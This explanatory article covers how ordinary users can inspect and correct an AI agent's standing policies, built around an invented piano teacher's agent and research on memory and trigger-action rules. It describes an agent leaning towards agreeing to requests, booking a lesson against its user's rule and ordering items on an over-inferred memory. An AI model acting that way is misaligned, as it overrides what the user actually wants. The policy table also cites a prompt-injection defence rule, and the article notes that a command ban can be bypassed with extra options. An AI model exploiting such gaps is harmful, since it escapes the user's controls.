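# How ordinary users can inspect and correct an AI agent's standing policies

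## What standing policies are and where an agent keeps them

A delegated agent is an AI system that takes actions for a person across services such as email, calendars, shops and file storage, unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions. A person who approved every step in advance would be doing most of the work, so the agent relies on standing policies, which are rules or learned tendencies that shape what it does in many future cases. "Don't book anything before 10 a.m." is a standing policy, and so is a habit of picking the cheapest seller, even if no one wrote it down. A bad standing policy applies again whenever a matching case comes up, often with nobody watching, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm once, in front of the person who asked. The person who has to find and correct the policy may never have written code.

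Researchers in human-computer interaction worked on versions of this problem for decades before language models. Mail filters let people write conditions for sorting their own messages. In programming by demonstration, a person performs a task once or twice and the software generalises from the example. Home automation uses trigger-action rules of the form "if this happens, do that". In interactive machine learning, a person corrects a system's outputs and watches how its behaviour changes. All of these put an untrained person in charge of a rule that would keep acting later, so the old user studies are still relevant to how people read, write and correct rules. Trigger-action rules are also still in use. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, some ChatGPT users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, though a language model now carries out the action.

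### How the agent turns text into actions

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a Claude model "never runs anything on its own". The model writes a structured request for a single operation, which is known as a tool call. Other software carries out the request, and the result goes back into the conversation.

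Ruth, an invented piano teacher with no technical training, has an agent that handles her email, calendar and small purchases. A parent writes to ask whether Thursday's lesson can move, and Ruth tells the agent to deal with it. The software around the model combines the company's instructions, a list of available tools, stored material about Ruth, and her request into one long text, the prompt. The model's first output is a tool call to read the calendar. The software runs the call, adds Thursday's entries to the prompt and queries the model again. The model's next call might move the lesson, and the one after that might send the reply. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to Ruth without making another tool call. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of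 tool calls.

Bolin also explains that every piece of the prompt has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it: system first, then developer, then user, then the model's own earlier messages. Codex gives the user's standing instructions the user role, so they rank below system and developer text.

The model keeps no record of Ruth between sessions. A policy lasts only if a program stores it and adds it to the prompt each time, software outside the model applies it, or training has built it into the model. An instruction that Ruth types into one chat is therefore not yet a standing policy, and it may be lost even during that chat. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code, its programming agent, that an instruction they gave only in conversation can disappear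 at that point.

### The places where a policy can sit

The company that makes the agent writes its opening instructions, which developers call the system prompt. Users see part of this text at best. Anthropic publishes a core system prompt for Claude, but the programmer Simon Willison reports that the published text omits blocks added for particular features and tools, such as memory and web search. Some of his evidence is Claude's own description of its prompt, which is weaker evidence than a copy of the text. Users cannot edit the system prompt, but they can override some of it. OpenAI assigns a level of authority to each rule in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, neither users nor developers can override the hard rules, but a user's request can outrank a default. For example, if a user asks for a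 roast, the model should generally supply one, despite a lower-ranked policy against abuse.

Custom instructions are text that the user writes and can read or edit at any time. In ChatGPT, they apply to all chats and are limited to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Products differ on when an edit takes effect. In Mistral's agent, an edit affects new tasks but not existing ones, according to Mistral AI's *Set custom instructions*. OpenAI's help page is inconsistent, stating in one place that updates apply immediately to existing conversations and in another that they appear only in future ones. In Mistral's product, a Skill, which is a packaged procedure for one kind of job, takes precedence over custom instructions while it is active.

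Saved memories are stored notes about the user or their wishes that the agent can use in later sessions. The user can ask for one to be saved ("remember that I teach on Thursdays"), or the system can save a detail it identifies as useful. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes an older arrangement, in which the user can delete separate items from a list. In the newer one, the system keeps updating a broad summary that the user can correct, though the summary does not show everything. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, uses the same material. In *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, Shlok (2026) reconstructed how the product works from the outside and concluded that ChatGPT maintains a background profile of the user, which the agent can use in its reasoning but cannot modify.

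Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Cowork, the company's agent for office work, uses the same memory as Claude in chat. Claude adds to this memory during a chat, and what comes up in Cowork carries back to chat. The memory appears as a list of topics, each a short file that the user can open, edit or delete. Sharing a memory is convenient for someone like Ruth, but a passing remark in a chat can later affect what the agent does with her calendar.

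Some agents also write working notes for themselves. Claude Code has two stores. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the user writes the CLAUDE.md files, which hold "instructions and rules", and Claude writes the auto memory, which holds "learnings and patterns". The automatic notes cover the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has given, ongoing work, and where to look things up. Auto memory is on by default in sessions on the user's own machine, so a correction typed once in irritation can become lasting policy without the user deciding that it should. The notes are plain text files that the user can read, change or delete. A saved note may have no effect on a session, because Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index file at the start, and the detailed notes stay out of the prompt until the model opens them. Such notes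 differ little from saved memories, and in Claude's chat product the distinction has mostly disappeared.

Permission settings hold rules that each allow a kind of action, block it, or require the user's approval. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists options that range from asking before every read or change, through allowing reads or low-risk actions, to allowing everything. The user can see and change this choice in the settings, sometimes separately for each connected account. A user can also create a rule by clicking "Always allow" on an approval card. However, the company defines the categories, and if an employer manages the account, the employer's policy takes precedence.

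Training gives an agent tendencies that are not stored in a file anyone can open. In a harmless example from Anthropic's account of tool use, Claude calls certain tools more reliably than custom-made tools that do the same job, because Anthropic optimised it on thousands of successful runs with those tools' formats. The difference does not come from the prompt. Training can shape tone, length and readiness to agree in the same way. A user can see such a tendency only in what the agent does, and can give an instruction against it but cannot delete it.

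These controls exist, but it is less clear how widely available they are. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six interface patterns, including rules that users set themselves and memory that users can inspect and edit. Their sample mixed commercial releases with open-source projects and systems from academic papers, so it cannot show how common either pattern is among the agents people use. They want regulators to require the patterns because developers could otherwise drop them for convenience or hide them deep in a settings menu.

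### Advisory and enforced rules

An advisory rule is text added to the prompt before the model generates anything. It makes some outputs more likely than others, but the model may not follow it. An enforced rule works through software outside the model, which can block a tool call after the model generates it and before any program carries it out.

Anthropic says in its Claude Code documentation that Claude treats both kinds of memory file as "context, not enforced configuration". Claude tries to follow them, but there is "no guarantee of strict compliance, especially for vague or conflicting instructions", and if two instructions contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Permission rules, according to the permissions page, "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". When permission rules conflict, Claude Code checks those that deny an action first, then those that require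 asking, then those that allow it, and applies the first match, so a broad ban always overrides a narrow exception.

By this test, the company's instructions, custom instructions, saved memories and the agent's own notes are all advisory. Even the text of a company's hard rules is advisory, because "not overridable" describes how the model should rank a rule against other text, and the model can get that ranking wrong. The company may also run separate checks. Trained tendencies are neither advisory nor enforced, since nobody gives them to the model as text and no outside program applies them. The permission settings are therefore the only place on the list where Ruth can put an enforced rule.

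The same rule can have different force depending on where a user sets it. If she types "never send an email without asking me" into the custom instructions box, she has given the model advice. If she chooses "Always ask" for her mail account, software holds each message until she answers. Mistral AI explains in its help text that custom instructions shape how the agent communicates with the user but do not change how tools execute.

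Enforcement has gaps too, because software blocks only what the rule describes. In Claude Code, a ban on commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not apply to the same command with an extra option in the middle. Anthropic says that such a ban "isn't a security boundary around the program". Bolin describes a similar limit in Codex, where the restrictions on files and network access cover the agent's own command-line tool, but tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own. Ruth could have a similar problem with her "Always ask" setting, which covers the connected mail app but may not apply if the agent can also open her webmail in a browser. In ChatGPT Work, Shlok found a separate record of the sites on which the agent may act.

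Enforced rules are also limited in what they can express. Software can recognise an outgoing email much more easily than it can recognise one that is too sharp with a parent who pays late. If Ruth wants the agent to avoid that tone, she has little choice but to write advice and see whether the model follows it.

### Ruth's five policies

Ruth's agent is imaginary, but every place in this table exists in products on sale in 2026.

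| Policy | Where it sits | Who wrote it | Can Ruth see it? | Can Ruth change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat text inside incoming emails as information, never as orders | Company's instructions | The company | No | No |
| "Don't book anything before 10 a.m." | Custom instructions | Ruth | Yes | Yes |
| "Ruth prefers the cheapest option" | Saved memory | The agent, after she once chose the cheapest printer paper | Yes, if she looks | Yes |
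| Ask before sending any email | Permission setting | Ruth, from the company's menu | Yes | Yes |
| Lean towards saying yes to requests | Training | Nobody, as a rule | Only in its effects | No, but she can instruct against it |

Suppose a parent asks for a Saturday lesson at nine and names the edition of Schubert that the child will need. Ruth tells the agent to handle the request. The agent adds the lesson to her calendar, orders a cheaper edition and drafts a friendly reply agreeing to everything. The reply waits for her approval because the permission rule covers email. The booking and the order take effect without her approval because she has set no such rule for her calendar or the shop.

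The wrong edition probably resulted from a note about printer paper that Ruth never wrote and may never have read. The early lesson is harder to trace. The model may have followed its trained tendency to say yes, or it may have taken "anything" to mean Ruth's own appointments and not her pupils' lessons. In the first case she needs a firmer rule, perhaps an enforced one, and in the second a clearer sentence would do. She can't tell which happened, because her only evidence is a nine o'clock lesson in her calendar.

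## Listing the policies in force

Ruth can at least find out which policies could have put the nine o'clock lesson in her calendar. To do that, she needs a list of the standing policies her agent works under. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini each spread this information over several screens, so she has to assemble the list herself. It makes sense to read the settings first, then look at what the product displays under its answers, then ask the agent, and finally request her data from the company if gaps remain.

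### Reading the settings

The rules Ruth wrote are the easiest to find because they are in the custom instructions box. In Gemini, the box is called "Instructions for Gemini" or, in some regions, "Saved info", according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Permissions and connected apps come next. When Gemini asks for approval, the choices are "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Ruth may have forgotten within a week that she clicked "Always allow".

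Scheduled tasks and skills belong on the list too, since they affect what the agent does long after Ruth sets them up. Anthropic's *Release notes* record that Claude's desktop app gained a section in February 2026 that groups skills, plugins and connected services. Since July, scheduled tasks in Cowork have been able to run even when all of the user's devices are offline.

Memory takes longer to go through. In ChatGPT it is under Settings > Personalization > Memory, and what appears there depends on the account. OpenAI says its memory summary may omit a detail because it is less relevant, does not suit a summary, or comes from a source that the product does not display individually. The first reason is a problem for an inventory, because a note about printer paper looks irrelevant until the agent shops for sheet music. Where the option exists, Ruth can switch back to the older list of saved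 memories, but that list was also incomplete. Willison (2025) noted in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* that from April 2025 ChatGPT could also draw on all of a user's past chats.

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Claude used to write a summary of the user's chats and update it daily. On 10 July 2026, Anthropic replaced the summary with separate, categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations, and on 25 August it added the editable list of topics. Separate entries suit an inventory much better than a summary because Ruth can check them one at a time. However, the switch could lose information. In August, Anthropic told users who thought Claude had forgotten something in the move to export their old memory by 9 September and paste the missing part back in. Someone who had kept a copy of the old summary could have compared it with the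 new entries.

Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, says users can see "exactly what Claude remembers about you". Even if that is right, memory is not the only thing that can influence a task. On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats. Each project has its own memory, which Claude may also use outside the project. A visible entry may also have no effect on a task, because Cowork sessions that run on the user's own computer do not use memory.

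Other people can write entries too. Claude Tag is a version of Claude for teams on the workplace chat program Slack. Anthropic explains that anyone in a channel can save, read and correct what it remembers there. If Ruth taught at a music school that used it, a colleague's instruction could govern work she delegated to it.

Gemini's equivalent is a memory summary that eligible users can view, edit and delete. Gemini can also use information from past chats and connected apps such as Gmail and Calendar, so an old email may affect a task directly. According to Google, its agent for longer jobs, called Tasks, saves code and .md files (plain text notes with simple formatting) on a remote computer while it works. These files can include sensitive details from connected apps, and the user can manage or clear them in the Task settings. They resemble the notes that Claude Code keeps for itself, and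 someone who reads only the memory summary could easily miss them.

### Looking under an answer

The settings show what a product has stored, but not what it used on a given occasion. ChatGPT comes closest to showing what it used. When it uses personal context, a Sources list may appear below the response, with items such as a past chat, a saved memory, a custom instruction, a file or an email. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. Ruth can therefore treat "Ruth prefers the cheapest option" as a likely influence if it is listed, but she can't rule it out if it isn't.

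When Claude searches old chats, it shows the search as a tool call and links to the chats it found. Gemini has a cruder check, described in Google's help pages from March 2026: an option called "Try without personalization" that regenerates a personalised response without the stored material. A very different second answer suggests that the stored material affected the first, but answers also vary by chance, and the comparison does not show which item was responsible.

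Each of these displays is tied to a conversation. Ruth's trouble began with a calendar entry and a parcel, so she would first have to find the conversation where she handed over the task.

### Asking the agent, then the company

The quickest way to list an agent's policies is to ask it, and both OpenAI and Google suggest doing so. Ruth can type "What do you know about me?" and get a plain-language answer that may combine items from several screens. That answer is a self-report, a model's statement about its own rules, reasons or likely behaviour, and the model can leave rules out or make them up. She should therefore look for each item in the settings before writing it down.

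That check is harder when the settings page shows the agent's self-report. Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026) described a settings option, which Google was preparing in June, that would prompt Gemini to tell users what information it had about them. Users who opened the answer from a settings menu could reasonably mistake it for a stored record.

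The slowest route is to request the data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Companies also offer their own exports, and Anthropic says that its exports include all memory data. Such a copy can contain things that no settings page displays, such as the message that led the system to save a memory. It doesn't show the company's own instructions or tendencies that come from training, because those are not data about Ruth. It can also be hard for an untrained person to read, which is partly why the best account of what these copies contain comes from researchers.

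### Where ChatGPT's memories came from

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed the ChatGPT records of 80 people who had obtained them through the GDPR's right of access and donated them. About a third of these people lived in the United States, so the right was useful to people outside Europe. The records contained conversations and technical details such as the time of each message. The researchers searched them for uses of "bio", the tool ChatGPT used to store, update or delete memories, and for the phrase that marked a successful update. They then traced each update to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 people.

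By the paper's count, ChatGPT started 96% of these entries without a request. A program searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", and found one in only 84 cases. The true share of requests may be somewhat higher, since people can ask in other words. The trigger words that the paper lists are also all English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed half of the requests, ChatGPT would still have started more than nine entries in ten without being asked. Users who list only what they remember asking the agent to save will miss nearly all of its memory.

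Many of the entries could also become policies. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort the entries by the kinds of mental state they described. Their percentages imply that about 38% of all entries recorded a preference, wish or goal.

The paper reports that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said, but this is a loose measure: the average share of a memory's words that also occur somewhere in the user's history. The memory "Ruth prefers the cheapest option" would score 80% if Ruth had typed every word except "prefers" at some point in five years of unrelated messages. The history also included earlier memories, so a mistaken memory could make a later one appear grounded. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%.

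In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the user's history. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the pairings and mostly agreed with its ratings. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories repeated or paraphrased what the user had said, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. Some memories got low ratings only because they came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases, ChatGPT had inferred too much. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved "User likes Nirvana."

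Neither test checks whether the user would want the memory to apply again. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), a reporter describes once requesting a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, after which ChatGPT remembered that the reporter did not care for lentils. The request was real, so a memory like this would probably pass as well grounded, but that doesn't settle whether one meal plan justifies a lasting rule about lentils. The same question matters most for Ruth's printer paper.

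The participants may not be typical users, since they were recruited through a website for paid research and each had at least 100 conversations. Their records also come from the saved-memory tool, so the proportions could differ under ChatGPT's newer summary.

### What people believe about memory

People need to know that an agent keeps standing policies before they can list them. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mainly about ChatGPT, and found four mental models of how the system's memory works. Some thought memory lasted only for a single chat. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data. A third group, often with some technical background, thought the system picked out or summarised points to keep, which is closest to how saved memories work. The rest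 said they did not know, and one participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature.

These beliefs affect what people do about a bad rule. A person who thinks memory ends with the chat will open a new chat to get rid of the rule, but a saved memory will still apply there. If they think the rule has gone into the training data, they have little reason to look for a delete button. One participant had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. The same participant complained that ChatGPT announced when it updated a memory but not which memory it was using, which OpenAI's Sources list now partly addresses. The participants were between 19 and 27 and better educated than average, so a broader group might well know less.

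For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT remembered about them. They wanted memory to be easier to see and control.

### Profiles that people can examine

Programs that adapt to a person need a user model, which is a stored description of that person's preferences, beliefs and other traits. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Judy Kay (2001) argued that this model should be scrutable, meaning that the person can examine it and find out how it came about. In her example, a personalised newspaper selects a story about a children's film for a reader called Jane. Jane should be able to see that the program rates her interest in such films highly, and that it bases the rating on several films she scored well and perhaps some she ordered.

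To make this possible, Kay's group stored the evidence for each belief about the user, along with its source and how the program interpreted it. Kay pointed out that Europe's 1995 data protection directive already entitled people to any available information about where their data came from. With such a record, Ruth would see only one order of printer paper listed beneath the note about cheap options, and would know at once how little evidence supported it. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues were still recommending that each memory show its origin.

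Her group also tested whether people would use such a display, and few did. Czarkowski and Kay (2003), in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, built a teaching website called Tutor3 that added or removed passages based on a student's answers to a few profile questions. A link at the foot of each adapted page, "How was this page adapted to you?", opened a list of the answers that had affected it. Students could then see added passages in green and removed ones in red. Five people tried it while thinking aloud. Three of them, including a third-year computer science student, needed help to find the link, and a browser fault opened the explanation for a fourth. All five could understand at least some of the explanation once it was open. In a field trial of an earlier version, 29% of the 113 registered students explored the adaptation at all, and about a quarter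 of those, roughly nine people, checked what the program had added or left out.

So a page can be easy to understand and still not help most people, because they never open it. These were small studies of an early website, but the case of the participant in China who never opened the memory page suggests that the problem persists.

Mikhail Parakhin, who used to run Microsoft's search engine Bing, says the team planned to let users see and edit their profiles in the first version of its memory feature (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team hid the profiles after finding that people were "ridiculously sensitive" to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies".

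That is one executive's recollection, and it does not include how many people objected. It fits with the unpleasant surprises that Chen and colleagues found, although their participants asked to see more, not less. Hiding seems a poor solution for a delegated agent, because it spares the person an insult but lets the agent go on acting on a judgement that nobody can correct. Much of the offence at Bing probably came from the wording. "Has narcissistic tendencies" is a verdict on someone's character. Ruth can disagree with "choose the cheapest edition unless told otherwise" without feeling accused, because it describes what the agent will do.

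### What to write down

A usable inventory needs six fields for each policy. The wording field should copy the stored text exactly, because a paraphrase can hide the ambiguity that caused the trouble. The origin field records who wrote the policy and on what evidence. The date shows whether the policy is older than some change in Ruth's life or in the product. For saved memories, the files that Dash and colleagues used contained both the triggering message and its time, so a company can hold this information even when its settings page omits it. The scope field describes the situations the rule is meant to cover, and Ruth will often have to supply it herself. The fifth field records whether the rule is advisory or enforced, which depends on where it is stored. Last use is the hardest field to fill in, and a display like ChatGPT's Sources helps only partly.

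Here is Ruth's list after she went through her settings, with invented dates. The first and last rows mark what she knows or suspects exists but cannot open.

| Wording | Origin | Date | Scope | Advisory or enforced | Last use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's instructions, text hidden | The company | Unknown | Unknown | Advisory | Presumably every task |
| "Don't book anything before 10 a.m." | Ruth, in custom instructions | 4 September | Not stated; she meant lessons as well | Advisory | In the prompt on 9 November, when the agent booked a lesson for nine |
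| "Ruth prefers the cheapest option" | The agent, from one order of printer paper | 12 October | Not stated; true of office supplies only | Advisory | Probably 9 November, for the Schubert |
| Mail account: "Always ask" | Ruth, from the company's menu | 4 September | Email sent through the connected account | Enforced | 9 November, when it held the reply for her approval |
| No text; the agent seems to agree to most requests | Probably training | Unknown | Unknown | Neither | Unknown |

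The Schubert is now easy to deal with, because the third row shows a rule that applies to everything but is based on a single purchase of paper. The lesson is harder to deal with, because the list shows that her 10 a.m. rule was in the prompt but doesn't show how the agent interpreted it.

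## Reading a rule and predicting what it will do

Ruth wrote "Don't book anything before 10 a.m." herself, but she did not foresee a nine o'clock lesson. People who automate their homes make similar mistakes with simpler trigger-action rules. The software does what these rules specify, and no language model interprets the wording, so a surprising result means the person expected the rule to do something else. Studies of these rules therefore isolate one part of Ruth's problem, which is that someone can read a short, plain rule and be wrong about what it will do.

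Trigger-action rules come naturally to people. *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (Andrao, 2025) recounts a 2006 study in which 20 people with no programming experience wrote 371 descriptions of what they wanted a smart home to do. About 95% of the descriptions took the form of a trigger-action rule. The participants also used "if" and "when" interchangeably, which causes some of the trouble people have in predicting what a rule will do.

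Ruth is going to a music festival from Thursday 19 to Sunday 22 November. Before leaving, she adds a line to her custom instructions: "When I am away, tell people I will reply on Monday." The agent could act on this at the wrong moment, or fail to stop. It could also interpret a word such as "people" more broadly than she meant.

### Acting at the wrong moment

In *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak divided triggers into events, which happen at an instant (someone enters the kitchen), and states, which last for a while (someone is in the kitchen). According to Andrao, they found that users often confused the two. In one of Andrao's examples, a rule turns on the kitchen light if the room is occupied and night has fallen. One reader imagines a person walking in after dark, while another imagines a person already in the room at dusk, and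 each will be surprised if the system handles only the other case.

Some combinations of triggers are harder to predict than others. Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner (2019), in *Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces*, take an example from Huang and Cakmak in which a person wants an email whenever they get to work on time. They write a rule that joins two events, arriving at work and the clock reaching nine. The email goes out only if they arrive at exactly nine, so someone who is punctual every day may never receive one. Two states, such as the door being open and the light being on, can both stay true for a while, so a rule that joins them could act once, when both become true, or keep acting for as long as both stay true. Huang and Cakmak found that people had no clear idea which of these a system does or should do.

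Ruth's "when I am away" can mean an event, the moment she leaves, or a state, the whole time she is gone. Under the first reading, the agent should write to all her pupils' parents on Thursday morning. Under the second, which is the one she means, it should answer whoever writes to her until she is back.

Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019), in *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, tested how well people predict what rules with bugs will do. They identified ten classes of bug, which concerned the order in which rules run, their timing, or users' mistaken expectations. They showed ready-made rules to 153 people online. Each participant saw rules built on one way of combining events and states, and half the rules contained a bug. For most of the ten classes, a bug made it harder for participants to predict what the rule would do. This suggests that users can't count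 on catching a faulty rule by reading it over, since these participants were reading carefully and knew they would have to answer a question.

Two of the ten classes are easy to find in Ruth's instruction. In "repeated triggering", a rule acts again and again because its condition stays true. In the example, a rule orders a pizza whenever its owner is within a mile of a pizza shop, and ends up ordering many. A parent who writes to Ruth three times on Friday might get three identical replies. In an "infinite loop", one rule triggers another, which triggers the first again. If the parent is also away and has automatic replies on, the two systems could in principle answer each other all weekend.

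### Whether better wording helps

If people confuse events with states, different words for each might help. Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues tested this in *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (2022) with 30 psychology students in Italy who had never programmed. The students read six descriptions of what someone wanted a smart home to do, each with one or two rules meant to achieve it. They then chose from four answers about what would happen. Two of the six descriptions came with faulty rules, one causing an infinite loop and the other repeated triggering.

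Each student saw half the rules with "if" throughout and the other half with "when" before events and "while" before states. Students answered 64% of questions correctly with "if" and 79% with "when" and "while". The wording made this difference even though both versions printed events and states in different colours.

Half the students in the study also read an explanation of how the system works through its rules in a repeating cycle, while the other half read only about the structure of the rules. Overall, the explanation made no reliable difference (76% correct with it, 68% without), but it did seem to help with faulty rules. When the rules used "if" and students had no explanation, 2 out of 15 gave the right answer about a faulty rule, fewer than the four or so expected from guessing. With the explanation, 7 out of 15 did. With both the explanation and "when" and "while" wording, 10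 out of 15 did. The groups were small, the exercise was done on paper, and nearly all the students were women of about 20.

The students rated their certainty at about 4 out of 5 whichever wording and description they had, and the small differences were not statistically significant. Their confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether they had understood a rule.

Later work suggests that "while" is the more useful of the two words. Andrao showed 81 people without programming experience rules in Italian and asked whether each trigger was a momentary event or something that lasted, so guessing would have been right half the time.

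| Word before the trigger | What the trigger described | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| "when" | Event | 43% |
| "if" | Event | 64% |
| "as soon as" | Event | 94% |
| "if" | State | 50% |
| "as long as" | State | 93% |
| "while" | State | 95% |

People did worse than guessing with "when", though they had preferred it to "if" for describing events. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (2025), a journal article on this research, therefore warns that "when" may help people no more than "if". This doesn't contradict the 2022 experiment, where "when" often appeared next to "while" and the contrast between them may explain the result. For Ruth, the practical advice is to write "while I am away" for something that should keep happening and "as soon as I leave" for something that should happen once.

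Good wording still leaves some people confused. When Zancanaro and colleagues interviewed 14 other people about the same rules, one could not see how "it's raining" differed from "it starts raining", since a water sensor would detect both.

### Failing to stop

Some actions, such as adding an entry to a database, are complete as soon as they happen, but a lamp that a rule switches on at six stays on until something switches it off. Palekar and colleagues, drawing on Huang and Cakmak, use the term "lack of action reversal" for the error of writing a rule to turn the light on and forgetting the one to turn it off. People may leave out the second rule because they think the first one covers it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* that Brackenbury and colleagues found users wrongly expected actions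 to revert by themselves.

A product's design can make this more or less likely. In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues checked eight commercial products, including Amazon Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT, against nine classes of error. All eight let users forget the reversal, and none warned them. The only errors that any product deliberately prevented were the confusing pairs of events or states, which SmartRules and Stringify both blocked. SmartRules gave events and states separate places in the rule, so users could not build the bad combination. Users could not make these errors in the other six products either, but only because those products lacked a feature that the rule needed.

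A custom instructions box accepts any sentence and has no separate fields for events and states, so users can make all nine classes of error in it, including those that a limited menu happens to prevent.

Whether Ruth's instruction has to be reversed later depends on how the agent carries it out. If the agent reads each incoming email and decides whether she is away, the replies should stop once it learns that she is back. If it switches on her mail program's automatic reply on Thursday, that setting stays on until someone switches it off. Her wording allows either method, and she may not know which one the agent chose. This is an inference from how such tools work, and no user study cited here has tested it.

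### Words that cover too much

Trigger-action studies are less useful for understanding vague language because users choose from menus, which exclude most vague terms. A user can pick "front door" or "9 p.m." from a list but can't pick "urgent" or "people". The closest equivalent is a missing condition. Palekar and colleagues give the example of someone who sets the porch light to go off at 11 p.m., forgets to add "and I am home", and comes home late to a dark house.

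People's success at turning a wish into a rule also varies widely by task. McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, asked 447 people to write policies for a smart home, among other tasks. More than 90% wrote a suitable policy for some scenarios, but nobody did for others.

With free text, the software also has to interpret the words. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (2024) describes a system that used a language model to turn spoken requests into home automations. It mostly did well, but when a user asked it to close the curtains "when I sleep on the sofa at noon", it left out the time. It also treated applause as a snap of the fingers. Current models are much stronger and would probably handle both requests, but even a better model has to guess at what the user never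 said, such as whether "people" includes Ruth's sister.

Words about manner are even harder to interpret precisely. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the behavior of a chat agent for guided reflection with its developers' instructions. The agent largely followed rules that anyone could check by counting. For example, 72% of its replies kept to a limit of two sentences. It did not follow rules about its disposition, such as not being too agreeable. It did not always follow countable rules either. About 40% of its turns contained several questions, although one version of the instructions asked for one at a time. Still, a user can draw a testable prediction from "two sentences at most" but almost none from "Be warm but professional."

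Three words in Ruth's instruction are too loose. "People" could include newsletters, her bank and strangers. "Tell" doesn't limit what else the agent may mention, so a reply explaining that she is at a festival until Sunday could reveal to a stranger that her house is empty. Palekar and colleagues class this kind of leak as a secrecy violation, and all eight products in their study allowed it. "Monday" is correct for this trip, but the instruction will still be there in December and will be wrong for any later trip that ends midweek.

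### How much applies to agents

The findings about readers should carry over to an agent's standing policies. People who confuse a moment with a stretch of time in "when it rains" will probably do the same with "when I am away". Some readers will probably also still expect an action to undo itself or feel sure of a wrong answer. The samples were mostly small or made up of students, though, and the two wording experiments were in Italian.

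These error rates probably don't apply to language models, because they depend on software that treats a rule the same way every time. A language model might sensibly send one reply instead of three, but it might also send one this Friday and three the next. The experiments tested only human readers, so we can only guess whether using "while" in a rule also makes a model's behaviour more predictable.

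There is little direct evidence about people reading instructions for agents. The closest study is *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), in which participants designed an emotional-support chatbot by writing its instructions. The researchers compared the traits participants expected, such as empathy or flattery, with a computed score. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. The score came from activity inside a small model as it processed the instructions, so the study doesn't establish that people were wrong about what the chatbot went on to say. It also concerned personality, whereas Ruth needs to know which emails will go out.

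Some participants in the study saw a chart of the predicted traits while they worked. The chart raised their trust in the chatbot but didn't change how they revised their instructions. Designers could do harm with a display that makes people more trusting without leading them to fix anything.

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people using agents for the first time. Some thought they had to break a task into steps and give the agent one step at a time. Others misunderstood when and why they needed to take over from the agent. Many felt that they had to get their first prompt exactly right. These users watched the agent work on single tasks, which gave them more chance to notice a mistake than a standing policy would. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), 16 people each wrote one project brief for an AI and another for a human colleague, so the study is about how people write instructions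 rather than how they read them. None of the three studies asked people to read a standing policy and predict what an agent would do under it.

### Predicting before accepting

People understand a rule better when they can see what it does in a particular situation. Zhao and colleagues gave 107 people sets of home automation rules and asked them to pick the set that met a goal. Some saw the rules as text, some saw the text with differences highlighted, and others saw displays of how the sets would behave. Text was enough for short, simple sets. For long and complicated ones, the behaviour displays helped significantly more people find the right answer without taking longer.

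In one of the paper's examples, a woman called Alice wants her front door locked whenever she is asleep and also throughout the night. One set of rules relocks the door only if she is asleep and it is night, so the door can stay unlocked while she naps in the afternoon. The corrected set looks much the same, while a third set has noticeably different wording but behaves exactly like the corrected one. Comparing the text therefore draws attention to the wrong differences. A user can find the difference that matters by asking what happens if someone unlocks the door during her nap.

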